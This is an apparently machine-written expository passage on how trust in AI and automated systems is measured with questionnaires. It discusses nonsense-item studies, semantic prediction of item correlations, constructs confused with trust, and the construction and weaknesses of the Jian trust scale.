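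The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Respondents filled in the real intelligence scale between the gavagai items and the question about meaning, so some may have settled on "intelligence" only in retrospect. Those who noticed that they had just answered the same questions twice in the same way would be more likely to do this, which would exaggerate the correlation of 0.94. The question order would not so easily explain why alpha was much lower among people who reported no meaning.

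The second study by Arias and colleagues is more worrying for users of factor analysis. They asked 548 people how accurately each of seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. The same people rated themselves on seven real adjectives for extraversion, such as "talkative" and "bold". By the usual standards, the invented adjectives made the better scale:

| Adjectives | Alpha | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
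|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.145 | 0.059 |
| Invented | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

The real adjectives had a chi-square of 174 with 14 degrees of freedom, so their RMSEA was √((174 − 14) ÷ (14 × 547)) = 0.145. They fitted badly partly because they had more content. "Assertive" and "bold", for example, are closer in meaning to each other than to "energetic". When the researchers allowed for such links, CFI rose to 0.96, though RMSEA remained mediocre at 0.09.

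Arias and colleagues then compared the one-factor model with a latent class model, which sorts people into separate groups instead of placing them along a line. They used several statistics, including the BIC, which balances fit against complexity and is lower for the better model. For extraversion, the one-factor model had a BIC of 10,063, lower than the 10,464 for three groups. For the invented adjectives, the three-group model had a much lower BIC than the one-factor model, at 7,701 against 8,749.

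Those three groups seemed to reflect response styles, which are habits of favouring certain answer options whatever the question says. About 51% of people scattered their answers, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8% mostly chose the midpoint. Some of those who chose "very inaccurate" may have been responding to the content, since it is arguably a sensible answer for someone who has no reason to think they are cethonit. Still, the groups did not differ in the amount of some trait. If they had, each step up the answer options should have indicated more of it, a pattern Arias and colleagues found for extraversion but not for the invented words.

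The near-perfect fit was misleading because fit indices only measure how well the model reproduces the correlations, and a mixture of response styles can produce the same correlations as a single factor.

### What remains of Maul's argument

Maul's claim about a "default expectation" is too broad. Arias and colleagues also gave their respondents seven meaningful statements. These came from a set whose original author had selected items that barely correlated, and factor analysis correctly found no factor. We should expect good statistics when items closely resemble each other, whether they are versions of the same question or all equally meaningless.

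Maul's main point still holds. Rhemtulla and colleagues distinguish between claiming that some attribute causes differences in people's answers and claiming that a particular attribute, such as trust, does. A high alpha and a well-fitting factor are at best evidence for the first, weaker claim, and the invented adjectives show that they can mislead even about that. Rhemtulla and colleagues agree with Maul that self-report measures may be particularly hard to validate, and that researchers should study how people arrive at their answers and include measures of behaviour. Another reply to Maul, *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* (2017), also disagrees somewhat with his demonstration but strongly agrees with his message.

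Maul did not claim that the standard checks are worthless. If a trust questionnaire had an alpha of 0.40, most of the variation in its scores could be noise, and the invoice team would be wise to find out why before using it. Poor results are a useful warning, but the extraversion adjectives show that a questionnaire with poor results is not always a bad one.

### Predicting the correlations from the wording

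If items correlate because they mean similar things, a computer that can compare meanings should be able to predict the correlations without any respondents. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Predicting Survey Responses*. They noted that anyone who agrees that today is Monday should also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and that people who like working somewhere will probably say they don't want to quit.

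One of their methods, latent semantic analysis, estimates how similar two texts are from the contexts in which their words appear across a large collection of writing. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80 although they share no words. "The radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" get only 0.01. Arnulf and colleagues calculated similarities for every pair of items in several workplace surveys, and checked how much of the variation in the actual correlations these similarities explained:

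| Respondents | Subject of the survey | Variation in item correlations explained by wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people in a financial company | Leadership | 79% |
| 255 people in a research agency | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 53% |
| 981 people in the Norwegian armed forces | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 47% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% |

The respondents had answered in Norwegian, while the researchers calculated the similarities in English. Meaning evidently mattered more than the exact words.

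The 79% figure depended partly on people who understood the subject. The methods could not recognise contradiction, and rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. Arnulf and colleagues therefore used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs of items should correlate negatively, and were right about 255 of the 264 pairs that did. A careful reader of the items could probably have supplied the same information without using the theory.

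Wording also predicted alpha. In the leadership survey, alphas calculated from similarities in item wording fell in the same broad quality band as those calculated from actual responses for 11 of 12 scales. Factor models generally fitted better where wording explained more of the correlations. Arnulf and colleagues concluded that writing items with overlapping meanings makes it easy to obtain good fit indices.

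Newer methods use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, trained such a model first on pairs of sentences, to separate statements that contradict each other, and then on correlations from existing surveys. They published its predictions for the correlations between 246 new items before collecting people's answers. The main analysis included 387 people. Across 30,135 pairs of items, predicted and actual correlations correlated at 0.59 after an adjustment for sampling error. For correlations between whole scales, the figure was 0.84.

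The model was less accurate for attitudes, the category that includes trust. Its predictions for attitude items correlated at only 0.34 with the real values, compared with 0.75 for items about work. It was also trained on tens of thousands of real correlations, so its predictions could reflect facts about people as well as about language. Without that extra training, the original embedding model's predictions correlated at only 0.33 with the real values across all items.

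Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared embeddings with the answers of 874,434 people to a 50-item personality questionnaire. Items closer in meaning tended to get more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46. That corresponds to only 21% of the variation, though this is much more than the 0.4% that Arnulf and colleagues found for personality. Embeddings also still have trouble with opposites. Statements with opposite implications for the same trait were about as similar (0.58) as statements about different traits (0.57).

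### The cost of near-synonyms

A researcher can get a high alpha for a trust questionnaire by asking whether the system is dependable, reliable, trustworthy and worthy of confidence. If 12 such items correlate at 0.70 on average, alpha is 0.97. Anyone could have predicted a high alpha from the similar meanings of the words, so the result provides little evidence about trust.

Near-synonyms can even make a questionnaire less useful. Suppose two questionnaires have four items each. The items in the first are near-synonyms of "reliable" and correlate at 0.80 with each other. The second asks whether the tool is reliable, whether it serves the office's interests, whether the clerk would let it approve a small payment, and whether the clerk feels safe when it is in charge. These items correlate at only 0.40. Each item in both questionnaires correlates at 0.30 with how often clerks leave flags unchecked.

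| Questionnaire | Alpha | Correlation of total score with unchecked flags |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Varied items | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The varied items predict behaviour better because each adds information that the others lack, while the fourth synonym mostly repeats the first three. Synonyms are still useful if the team only wants to know whether clerks find the tool reliable, because repetition reduces the effect of careless ticks. But a team that drops items to raise alpha may drop the ones that made the questionnaire measure trust rather than perceived reliability.

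Overlapping wording can also inflate correlations between questionnaires (*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires*, 2026). If a trust scale and a satisfaction scale both ask whether the system "works well", their correlation is weak evidence that satisfied users are more trusting.

### Predictable correlations do not make answers empty

A computer can predict which answers go together, but a survey is still needed to find out what the answers are. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one agree perfectly, for reasons anyone can work out in advance, and both still measure the temperature. Likewise, the invoice team may know before the survey that clerks who call the tool dependable will also say they trust it, but it doesn't know whether they will choose 3 or 6, or whether explanations will change their choice.

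*Measuring the menu, not the food* argues that many correlations reflect language, but it accepts that wording cannot predict which level a respondent will choose at the start of a survey. Once a respondent has answered the first four or five items of a leadership questionnaire, the later answers become fairly predictable. This is a good reason to ask fewer repetitive questions, but the first few answers still have to come from the respondent.

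We should also expect the wording of items to predict answers if people read the items and answer consistently. If they ticked boxes at random, the wording would not predict their answers. People's answers also sometimes form groups that the wording does not suggest. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the embeddings, plausibly because people experience these symptoms together even though their descriptions are not similar. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that language models capture important aspects of how human beliefs fit together. Some successful predictions may therefore reflect knowledge about people rather than synonyms in the items.

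Uher (2025) goes further in *Statistics is not measurement*. In Yanitski and Westbury's summary, Uher argues that ratings are judgements about statements, and that psychologists confuse them with measurements of the things the statements describe. This is a serious objection to treating "The system is dependable" as a measurement of dependability. It is less damaging for trust, because a person's judgement about whether a system will serve them well is at least part of trust. The team would still have to show that clerks base that judgement on their experience of the tool and not on its tidy screen.

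### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Suppose the team's 12-item questionnaire has an alpha of 0.94 and an excellent one-factor fit. The clerks may differ in how much they trust the tool, how much they like it, how they use the answer options, or what they think "trust" means. Any of these differences could produce the same statistics, but they imply different results in other tests.

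| Main source of the ratings | How clerks explain their ratings | Effect of making the tool less accurate but just as pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Mostly by its errors and what they would let it do | Ratings fall clearly once clerks notice |
| Liking | Mostly by its appearance, tone or convenience | Ratings fall only slightly |
| Response style | With no reason connected to the tool | Ratings hardly change |
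| Private meanings of "trust" | With reasons that vary widely between clerks | Ratings fall for some clerks and not others |

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks respondents what a question meant to them and how they chose their answer. *Evaluation procedures for survey questions* lists this among the methods that need only a little new data. Arias and colleagues asked just one open question, and it still revealed groups with alphas of 0.97 and 0.55 when the overall alpha was 0.92. However, people can invent reasons afterwards, and Madans and Beatty observe in *Discussion* that methods of evaluating questions generally require a great deal of interpretation by the investigator. The team could reduce these problems by interviewing clerks immediately after they answer, and by having two people classify the replies independently, as Arias and colleagues did.

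Comparing rival statistical models is most useful for detecting response styles. Besides the latent class model, Arias and colleagues used a model that gives each person a general tendency to choose high or low ratings regardless of the items' content. This tendency accounted for only 5% or 6% of the variation the items shared among people who read "gavagai" as intelligence or personality, but 69% among those who gave it no meaning. The method needs items worded in both directions, since someone who agrees with twelve favourable statements may simply tend to agree with any statement. It can't separate trust from liking, because both can vary smoothly from low to high and push ratings in the same direction.

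Arnulf and colleagues suggest testing correlations against what the items' wording predicts, instead of against zero. If trust and willingness to delegate correlate much more strongly than the wording predicts, something else must explain the excess, though it could still be a response style. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) discusses how to include the wording in a factor model as a prior expectation without counting it as evidence from respondents.

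Separating trust from liking requires an experiment, such as the exercise with the less accurate tool. The invoice team could also borrow a check from the nonsense studies. In its randomised comparison of versions with and without explanations, it could ask every clerk to rate the statement "The system is cethonit". If explanations raised agreement with this statement as much as they raised agreement with "I can trust the system", the team would have good reason to suspect that clerks were rating everything more generously.

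## Trust and the attitudes and behaviour it is confused with

Many questionnaire items concern things that usually accompany trust, such as liking a system or using it often. A clerk may therefore read every statement carefully, answer it honestly and still give the invoice team information about something other than trust.

An airline pilot may distrust an autopilot that has twice changed altitude for no apparent reason, and still use it for most of each flight because her employer requires it. Her flight records would show that she relies on it for hours every day, but this reflects the company's rules and not her attitude. The table lists nine things that people confuse with trust, and how each could differ from a pilot's trust in an autopilot.

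| | What it is | How it can come apart from trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | A person's estimate of whether a system deserves trust | After a repair, a pilot accepts that the autopilot is safe but still can't take her eyes off the altimeter |
| Actual trustworthiness | Whether the system deserves trust | A pilot trusts an autopilot with a faulty sensor that nobody has noticed |
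| Reliance | Following, using or delegating to the system | A pilot must use an autopilot she distrusts, or trusts it but flies by hand to stay in practice |
| Intention to use | A plan to rely on the system | A pilot plans to use it on a night flight because she will be tired, though she expects to have to correct it |
| General propensity to trust | A stable readiness to trust, whatever the system | A pilot who trusts most machines distrusts this one |
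| Situational trust | Trust in a system under particular circumstances | A pilot trusts it at cruising height but not when landing in a crosswind |
| Confidence | An expectation that the system will do well, even if nothing is at stake | A pilot is sure it would land the plane in a simulator, but would not let it land one full of passengers |
| Familiarity | Knowledge of the system from experience or from other people | After 2,000 hours, a pilot knows exactly which faults to expect |
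| Liking | Finding the system pleasant | A pilot enjoys its clear display but checks every altitude it sets |

### Belief, attitude and action

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers that reported experiments on trust in AI. Only 22 defined trust, using 11 different definitions. The review draws three elements of trust from these definitions and from older research on trust between people: the person is vulnerable, expects a good outcome, and holds an attitude that may or may not lead to action.

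The review by Vereschak and colleagues illustrates how trust differs from related attitudes and behaviour with the example of a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. A patient who expects the treatment to fail but has no alternative may take it without trusting the doctor. Another may trust the doctor but not take the treatment because they can't afford it. If the illness is mild and the treatment harmless, Vereschak and colleagues would call the patient's attitude confidence, because little can go wrong. By this standard, volunteers with nothing at stake can show confidence but not trust. Only three of the 11 definitions of trust mentioned vulnerability.

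Perceived trustworthiness is probably the hardest of the nine to separate from trust. A person can consider a surgeon excellent without needing an operation, and so without being vulnerable to the surgeon. For someone about to have the operation, the opinion and the trust usually go together, though the pilot watching her altimeter shows that they need not. Actual trustworthiness is easier to distinguish from trust in principle, but it can be difficult to measure. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, notes that researchers only sometimes treat it as an objectively measurable property. Engineers can count an autopilot's altitude errors per thousand hours, but whether that error rate is good enough depends on the flight.

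General propensity to trust is broader than situational trust. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a widely used scheme by Hoff and Bashir, who divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on current circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. A pilot who would rate her trust at 6 in cruise and 2 in a crosswind landing might answer a general question about trust with either number, depending on which situation she remembers.

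Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, built a questionnaire for this narrower kind of trust. People scored differently after watching a video of a near failure than after videos without one. Any trust measure should show this difference, so the more important finding is that situational trust was statistically separable from general trust in automation.

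### Two definitions that call for different items

Lee and See define trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help a person achieve their goals. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in a 1995 paper on trust within organisations, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". This willingness must be based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person, whether or not the person can monitor or control that party.

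Both definitions involve an expectation and possible harm, but they lead to different questionnaire items. The invoice team might write "The tool will judge invoices correctly when I can't check them" for Lee and See's definition, and "I would let the tool approve invoices without checking its decisions" for Mayer's.

Suppose Anna expects the tool to judge 98 invoices out of 100 correctly and herself to judge 99 correctly. Ben expects the tool to get 90 right and himself only 70. Anna should agree more strongly with the item about correct judgements, and Ben with the item about letting the tool decide, so which clerk appears more trusting depends on the item.

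Ben's willingness partly reflects a low opinion of his own ability. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes Lee and Moray's 1994 proposal that operators rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Researchers who ask about willingness should therefore ask about self-confidence too. Willingness items can also turn into questions about intention to use.

Items about expectations have a different weakness, since they can end up measuring how good people think the system is. In Mayer's model, trust comes from a person's general propensity to trust and their judgements of the other party's ability, benevolence (whether it means well by them) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept). Trust then leads to risk-taking if it outweighs the perceived risk. A researcher who follows Mayer would therefore count "The tool is accurate" as an item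 about a cause of trust, while one who follows Lee and See could more easily count it as an item about trust itself.

### Eight items that look alike

The eight items below come from five published questionnaires. The Jian scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) is the most popular trust questionnaire. Madsen and Gregor's (2000) questionnaire concerns trust in computers that give advice, and Merritt's (2011) was written for an automated weapon detector (AWD). Chien and colleagues (2018) asked about smartphones and satellite navigation, and Deb and colleagues (2017) asked pedestrians about fully autonomous vehicles (FAVs). All eight items appear in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, which reprints questionnaires from the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed.

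| Item | Questionnaire | What it touches | Who might agree without trusting the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the system" | Jian | Trust, as the respondent understands the word | Someone who only means that it seldom breaks down |
| "The system is reliable" | Jian | Perceived trustworthiness | A clerk who thinks it reliably serves its manufacturer |
| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian | Familiarity | A pilot who knows all its faults |
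| "I have confidence in the advice given by the AWD" | Merritt | Confidence | A volunteer with nothing at stake |
| "I like using the system for decision making" | Madsen and Gregor | Liking | Someone who enjoys a second opinion and usually ignores it |
| "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself" | Madsen and Gregor | Reliance, as the person describes it | A beginner who thinks the system is poor but better than guessing |
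| "I prefer to use a smart phone to make decisions under high workload situations" | Chien | Intention to use | A busy person with no better option |
| "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" | Deb | Situational trust | A pedestrian who assumes that somebody is ready to brake |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, believing the system rather than oneself is partly a belief and partly a decision-making habit.

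All eight look like trust items because people who trust a system would usually agree with them. Someone judging an item's face validity is likely to imagine a trusting user and ask whether that user would agree, but asking whether a distrustful user would disagree is just as important.

In a hypothetical group of 100 experienced pilots, 70 trust their autopilot. All 70 say they are familiar with it, but so do 28 of the other 30. Of the 98 who say they are familiar with it, 71% trust it, compared with 70% of the whole group, so this answer is almost no evidence of trust. If 66 of the trusting pilots and 4 of the others agree that they can trust the autopilot, 94% of those who agree do trust it.

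An item about a cause or an effect of trust can carry some information about trust, but it misleads when something changes that cause or effect directly. If a training course raised ratings of familiarity by 3 points and left ratings on the other 11 items of the Jian scale unchanged, the mean score would rise by 0.25, and it would be wrong to report that the course had raised trust.

### Two naming errors

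In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures concern the same construct because they share a label. The jangle fallacy is assuming that they concern different constructs because their labels differ.

Research on trust in AI is prone to the jingle fallacy because studies use the word "trust" for different things. Of the 45 studies that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed, 13 started from Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. One defined trust as the degree to which people consider AI trustworthy, which is perceived trustworthiness. Another included an intention to keep using an algorithm in its definition, and a third defined trust as confidence that a virtual assistant would reliably deliver a service. Averaging the results of these studies would combine findings about different constructs.

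Questionnaires have the same problem. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* counted 30 measures of trust, 16 of them types of self-report, and matched them to the six components of Mayer's model, only one of which is trust itself. Counting only the parts of each questionnaire that researchers commonly use, the 16 divide as follows:

| What the self-report measure covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 |
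| Trust and perceived trustworthiness | 7 |
| Perceived trustworthiness only | 2 |
| General propensity to trust only | 2 |

Despite its name, the Trust in Automated Systems Test covers only perceived trustworthiness. Its items cover how well people understand a system and how well the system performs. The review's counts depend on judgement, because its authors did most of the matching themselves. They also list home-made scales under trust, although they describe these scales as too varied to represent any one component of the model.

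The jangle fallacy can occur within a single questionnaire. Deb and colleagues classify feeling safe to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle as "attitude", but feeling comfortable when a relative does so as "trust". The two items might produce somewhat different ratings, but it is hard to see why they should measure different constructs.

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, tried to clear up the terminology. They examined 173 experiments and identified 62 trust questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers had written their own questions, while nearly half had used one of just 12 questionnaires. Razin and Feigh then sorted the parts of the better-tested questionnaires into ten factors. One factor was the belief that a system is capable, which earlier work had given names such as competence, performance, functionality and usefulness.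 This belief was a factor in 19 of 25 questionnaires with several parts, whereas general trust was a factor in 14, intention to use in 12, emotional responses such as liking in 11, and familiarity in 6.

Conversely, researchers had used the word "reliance" for things other than behaviour: the belief that a system performs reliably, the belief that it will follow rules and norms, and the intention to use the system.

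New labels can also cause confusion. Razin and Feigh's factor for emotional responses includes warmth, comfort, dominance and professionalism, though they acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that these belong together. They also treat the belief that a system is capable as a form of trust, which they call "capability-based trust", while *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats perceived ability as part of perceived trustworthiness. Razin and Feigh concede that the distinction between trust and its causes is not sharp and may be of limited use. But a researcher needs some such distinction to understand why the pilot still watches her altimeter after the repair, because the pilot's opinion of the autopilot's ability doesn't explain it.

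### Two trust scales that barely agree

Researchers can check for the jingle fallacy by giving the same people two questionnaires that share a label. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compares the Jian scale with a scale that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 from Madsen and Gregor's. The Chancey scale follows Lee and See's account, in which people base their trust on what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose).

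The data came from 129 students in four experiments with a simple flight simulator, where an imperfect alarm helped them monitor the aircraft. Some students gave higher ratings than others throughout, and each student's ratings could change from trial to trial. A multilevel factor analysis models these two kinds of variation separately, so that differences between students are not mistaken for changes within one student.

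Yamani and colleagues found that the Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related, in large part because the Jian scale's distrust items did not predict any part of the Chancey scale. The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three parts, but with small to medium effects.

The experiments supported different conclusions about trust depending on which scale was used. In one, the Chancey scale showed lower trust when the students' steering task was harder, but the Jian scale showed no such effect. In another, the Jian scale showed higher trust when students did three tasks at once instead of two, but the Chancey scale showed no difference.

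The sample is fairly small for such a complicated model, and all the students worked with the same type of alarm. The relation may also be weak partly because the analysis combined trust and distrust into one overall score on the Jian scale. If trust and distrust are only loosely connected, that score may not relate strongly to anything. The comparison does not show which scale, if either, measures trust better, but it is good evidence against treating the two scores as interchangeable.

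### Benevolence and integrity in ratings of an AI

Distinctions made in theory may also not appear in people's answers. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) asked 403 American adults to read a short description of a new AI model and, before talking to it, rate it on 11 items. The items came from an existing scale based on Mayer's three dimensions of ability, benevolence and integrity. In a statistical model with a separate factor for each dimension, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so they shared about 93% of their variation.

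Liu and colleagues checked whether each factor was more closely related to its own items than to any other factor. Benevolence and integrity failed this common check because their typical correlations with their own items, about 0.81 and 0.90, were lower than the correlation between the two factors, 0.966. A model that merged the two fitted almost equally well, with a CFI of 0.955 against 0.957 when they were separate. The researchers therefore combined them as "human-like trust", as the scale's creators had done, and kept "functionality trust" separate.

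Perhaps people don't distinguish benevolence from integrity in a machine, though they can easily do so in other people. A kind friend may break promises, and a scrupulous tax inspector may not care about anyone's happiness. It is less obvious how the two traits would differ in a chatbot.

The items may also be flawed. In one benevolence item, respondents judge whether the AI is "sincerely concerned" about users' problems, and sincerity sounds more like integrity. Liu and colleagues noticed that this item also overlaps heavily with another benevolence item, about caring for "our well-being". That overlap would make the benevolence items correlate with each other but would not explain why they correlate so strongly with the integrity items.

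A third possibility is that respondents lacked the information to answer the items. The description praised the model's technology but did not mention whose interests it served or whether it followed any rules, so people may have answered both sets of items from one general impression of the model's character.

However, respondents evidently judged what the AI could do separately from whether it meant well. Half of them read that the model was Chinese and half that it was American. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not change functionality trust.

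An experiment could help researchers choose between the explanations. Some people would read about an AI that follows its published rules strictly but exists to increase its owner's sales. Others would read about one that its developers built to serve users but that often breaks its own rules. If ratings of benevolence and integrity then moved in opposite directions, that would suggest that people make the distinction and that the items can measure it, so the most likely explanation for the 0.966 would be a lack of information. If the ratings still moved together, researchers could ask respondents to explain the difference between benevolence and integrity in their own words. Clear answers would suggest that the items are bad, while puzzled answers would suggest that people don't apply the distinction to AI. Until such an experiment is done, reporting separate benevolence and integrity scores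 from these items would risk the jangle fallacy.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some people would say that software has no benevolence or integrity, so nobody should expect sensible ratings of either. On this view, people can rely on machines but can't trust them. If a colleague promises to check an invoice and doesn't bother, you may feel betrayed. A collapsed shelf may annoy you, but it hasn't betrayed you, because it never had any intentions towards you. An invoice tool is more complicated than a shelf, but it arguably has no more goodwill.

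Aquilino and colleagues report that some researchers think theories of trust between people cannot be applied directly to machines. McKnight and colleagues held that technology lacks volition and moral agency, and proposed three other qualities for people to judge it by: functionality, reliability and helpfulness.

The usual reply is that people treat computers as social actors, attributing human characteristics to devices and responding accordingly. Aquilino and colleagues consider this especially relevant to AI, which people often describe as able to reason. If users have the same kind of attitude towards a chatbot as towards a person, researchers can study that attitude whatever the chatbot is really like.

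This reply is good enough for measurement, but it does not refute the objection. A critic could accept that users trust chatbots but insist that their trust is misplaced. Defenders can add that Lee and See's definition requires only goals, uncertainty and vulnerability, and that a pilot has all of these when she uses an autopilot. The critic may answer that this definition describes an expectation and leaves out what makes trust special. The disagreement is then largely about which attitude to call trust.

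The objection also raises the question of whom or what people trust. A clerk who learned that the invoice tool secretly favoured its manufacturer might well feel betrayed by the manufacturer rather than by the tool. Razin and Feigh found that some questions about general trust concern the people who designed, built or sold a system. A clerk could trust the tool's arithmetic and distrust the company, so a score that combines trust in both would be hard to interpret.

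This dispute affects items with moral language most. Someone who thinks software can't have integrity may disagree with the Jian item "The system has integrity" and so get a lower trust score than a colleague who trusts the tool just as much. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a newer questionnaire designed for robots, lets people decline questions that don't apply. Razin and Feigh advise against the word "benevolence" for machines because it may imply kindness and goodwill. The invoice team could instead ask whether the tool flags invoices in the office's interest, which a clerk can answer without deciding whether software can have moral qualities.

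## The Jian scale: how the most used trust questionnaire was built and tested

The Jian scale, also called the Trust between People and Automation scale or the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 statements. One of them, "The system has integrity", was included because ten students in Buffalo, New York, rated "honor" and "integrity" as similar words. Gutzwiller and colleagues found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unchanged.

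Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described how they built the scale in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, two years before the scale appeared in a journal in 2000. They complained that earlier questionnaires reflected whichever theory of trust the researcher favoured. They also thought researchers had assumed, without checking, that distrust is the opposite of trust and that trust in machines resembles trust in people. To investigate, they borrowed a method from a 1996 study of sitting, which had found that comfort and discomfort involve different things.

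### From 138 words to 12 statements

Seven graduate students of English or linguistics first sorted 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri by whether they were related to trust positively, negatively or not at all. The students also described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied another 38 words. Jian and colleagues then removed 60 words that most of the students considered irrelevant or that some related positively to trust and others negatively, such as "assertion". But they kept all words from earlier questionnaires regardless of the ratings, including "familiarity", which the students had rated as unrelated to trust. Jian and colleagues report that 96 words remained, although 138 + 38 − 60 is 116.

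Next, 120 students rated how strongly each word related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust between people and automated systems. The five words most closely related to trust in machines were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". For trust between people they were "trustworthy", "honesty", "loyalty", "reliability" and "integrity". Jian and colleagues concluded that people think about the two kinds of trust in much the same way. But it is hard to say what loyalty in a machine would be, and some students may have ignored the machine and rated only how loyalty relates to trust.

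The researchers kept the highest-rated and lowest-rated words, 30 in all. Another 30 students, ten for each kind of trust, each rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from "totally different" to "almost the same", which took one to two hours. On one screen, for example, students rated how similar "love" and "sneaky" were in relation to trust between people and automated systems.

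To check that ten students were enough, Jian and colleagues measured how much the average ratings changed as they added each student. The changes became small after eight or nine students. But a tenth student contributes only a tenth of the average, so even one who disagreed strongly with the other nine couldn't change it much. If students' ratings varied randomly around a common average, this measure would be 45 times smaller at the tenth student than at the second. It was 43 times smaller for trust between people and 140 times smaller for trust in machines, though the 140 depends heavily on how much the second student happened to differ from the first.

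Finally, Jian and colleagues grouped the words using cluster analysis. This method joins the two most similar words, then the next most similar words or groups, until everything belongs to a single tree. The researcher chooses where to cut the tree, which determines the number of groups. Jian and colleagues aimed for roughly the 11 to 13 groups that an earlier factor analysis had suggested. They cut the tree for machines into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each.

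| | Statement | Words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm |
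| 6 | I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence |
| 7 | The system provides security | security |
| 8 | The system has integrity | honor, integrity |
| 9 | The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty |
| 10 | The system is reliable | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy |
| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

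Respondents answer each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). In the original method, the researcher reverse-scores the first five answers and averages all 12.

The students rated words rather than systems, and the report describes no trial in which people answered the finished statements about an autopilot, an alarm or any other system. Jian and colleagues openly called the scale "proposed" and suggested testing it by making a system gradually worse and checking whether people relied on the system less and gave it lower scores. They had also developed the scale around trust in automated systems generally, whereas most researchers now use it to ask about one particular system.

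### What the correlation of −0.95 describes

Jian and colleagues based their claim that trust and distrust are opposites on ratings by the 120 students. For each word, they averaged the students' ratings of how strongly it related to trust, and did the same for distrust. Across all the words, the two averages correlated at −0.95 for trust in machines, so Jian and colleagues concluded that researchers don't need separate scales for trust and distrust.

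This correlation compares words rather than people, so it can't support a claim about attitudes. Because no student rated both trust and distrust, the data can't show whether people who trust a system more also distrust it less. The students could all agree that "reliability" suggests trust and "cheat" suggests distrust, and still have mixed feelings about their own computers.

Wealth and debt show how a correlation across words can differ from a correlation across people. If one group rated how closely words relate to wealth and another rated how closely they relate to debt, "savings" would score high for wealth and low for debt, "bankrupt" would do the reverse, and the correlation across words would be strongly negative. But homeowners often have both more wealth and more debt than tenants, so the correlation across people could be positive.

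Scharowski and colleagues later gave the scale to people who had just watched an AI system and found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust. This figure concerns how strongly attitudes go together, while the original −0.95 concerns what words mean, so the two don't conflict, although Scharowski and colleagues present them as a contrast.

### Odd items

Some statements are only loosely connected to the words they represent. "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love". "The system is honest" could have represented the same group, but it would be a very different question about an invoice tool. Statement 3 covers intent, action and outputs at once, so a clerk who suspects the outputs but not the intent cannot answer it accurately. "The system provides security" makes sense for a burglar alarm but is puzzling when applied to a translation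 program.

The item "I am familiar with the system" is the oddest. The word it was based on did not group with any other word in any of the three cluster analyses. It also stood alone in the factor analysis, which Jian and colleagues interpreted as a sign that familiarity is a unique component of trust. But a word that resembles none of the other trust words may equally well describe something other than trust, as the students of English had thought at the start.

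Later data support the students. In the model that Scharowski and colleagues preferred, the familiarity item had a loading of only 0.49, so the trust factor explained 24% of the variation in its answers, compared with 92% for "reliable". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports that familiarity correlated at between 0.33 and 0.39 with the total of the other 11 items, the lowest correlation of any item in the scale. A weakly related item can still add information, but this one seems to add information about experience with the system, which researchers can report separately.

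### What the database's percentages mean

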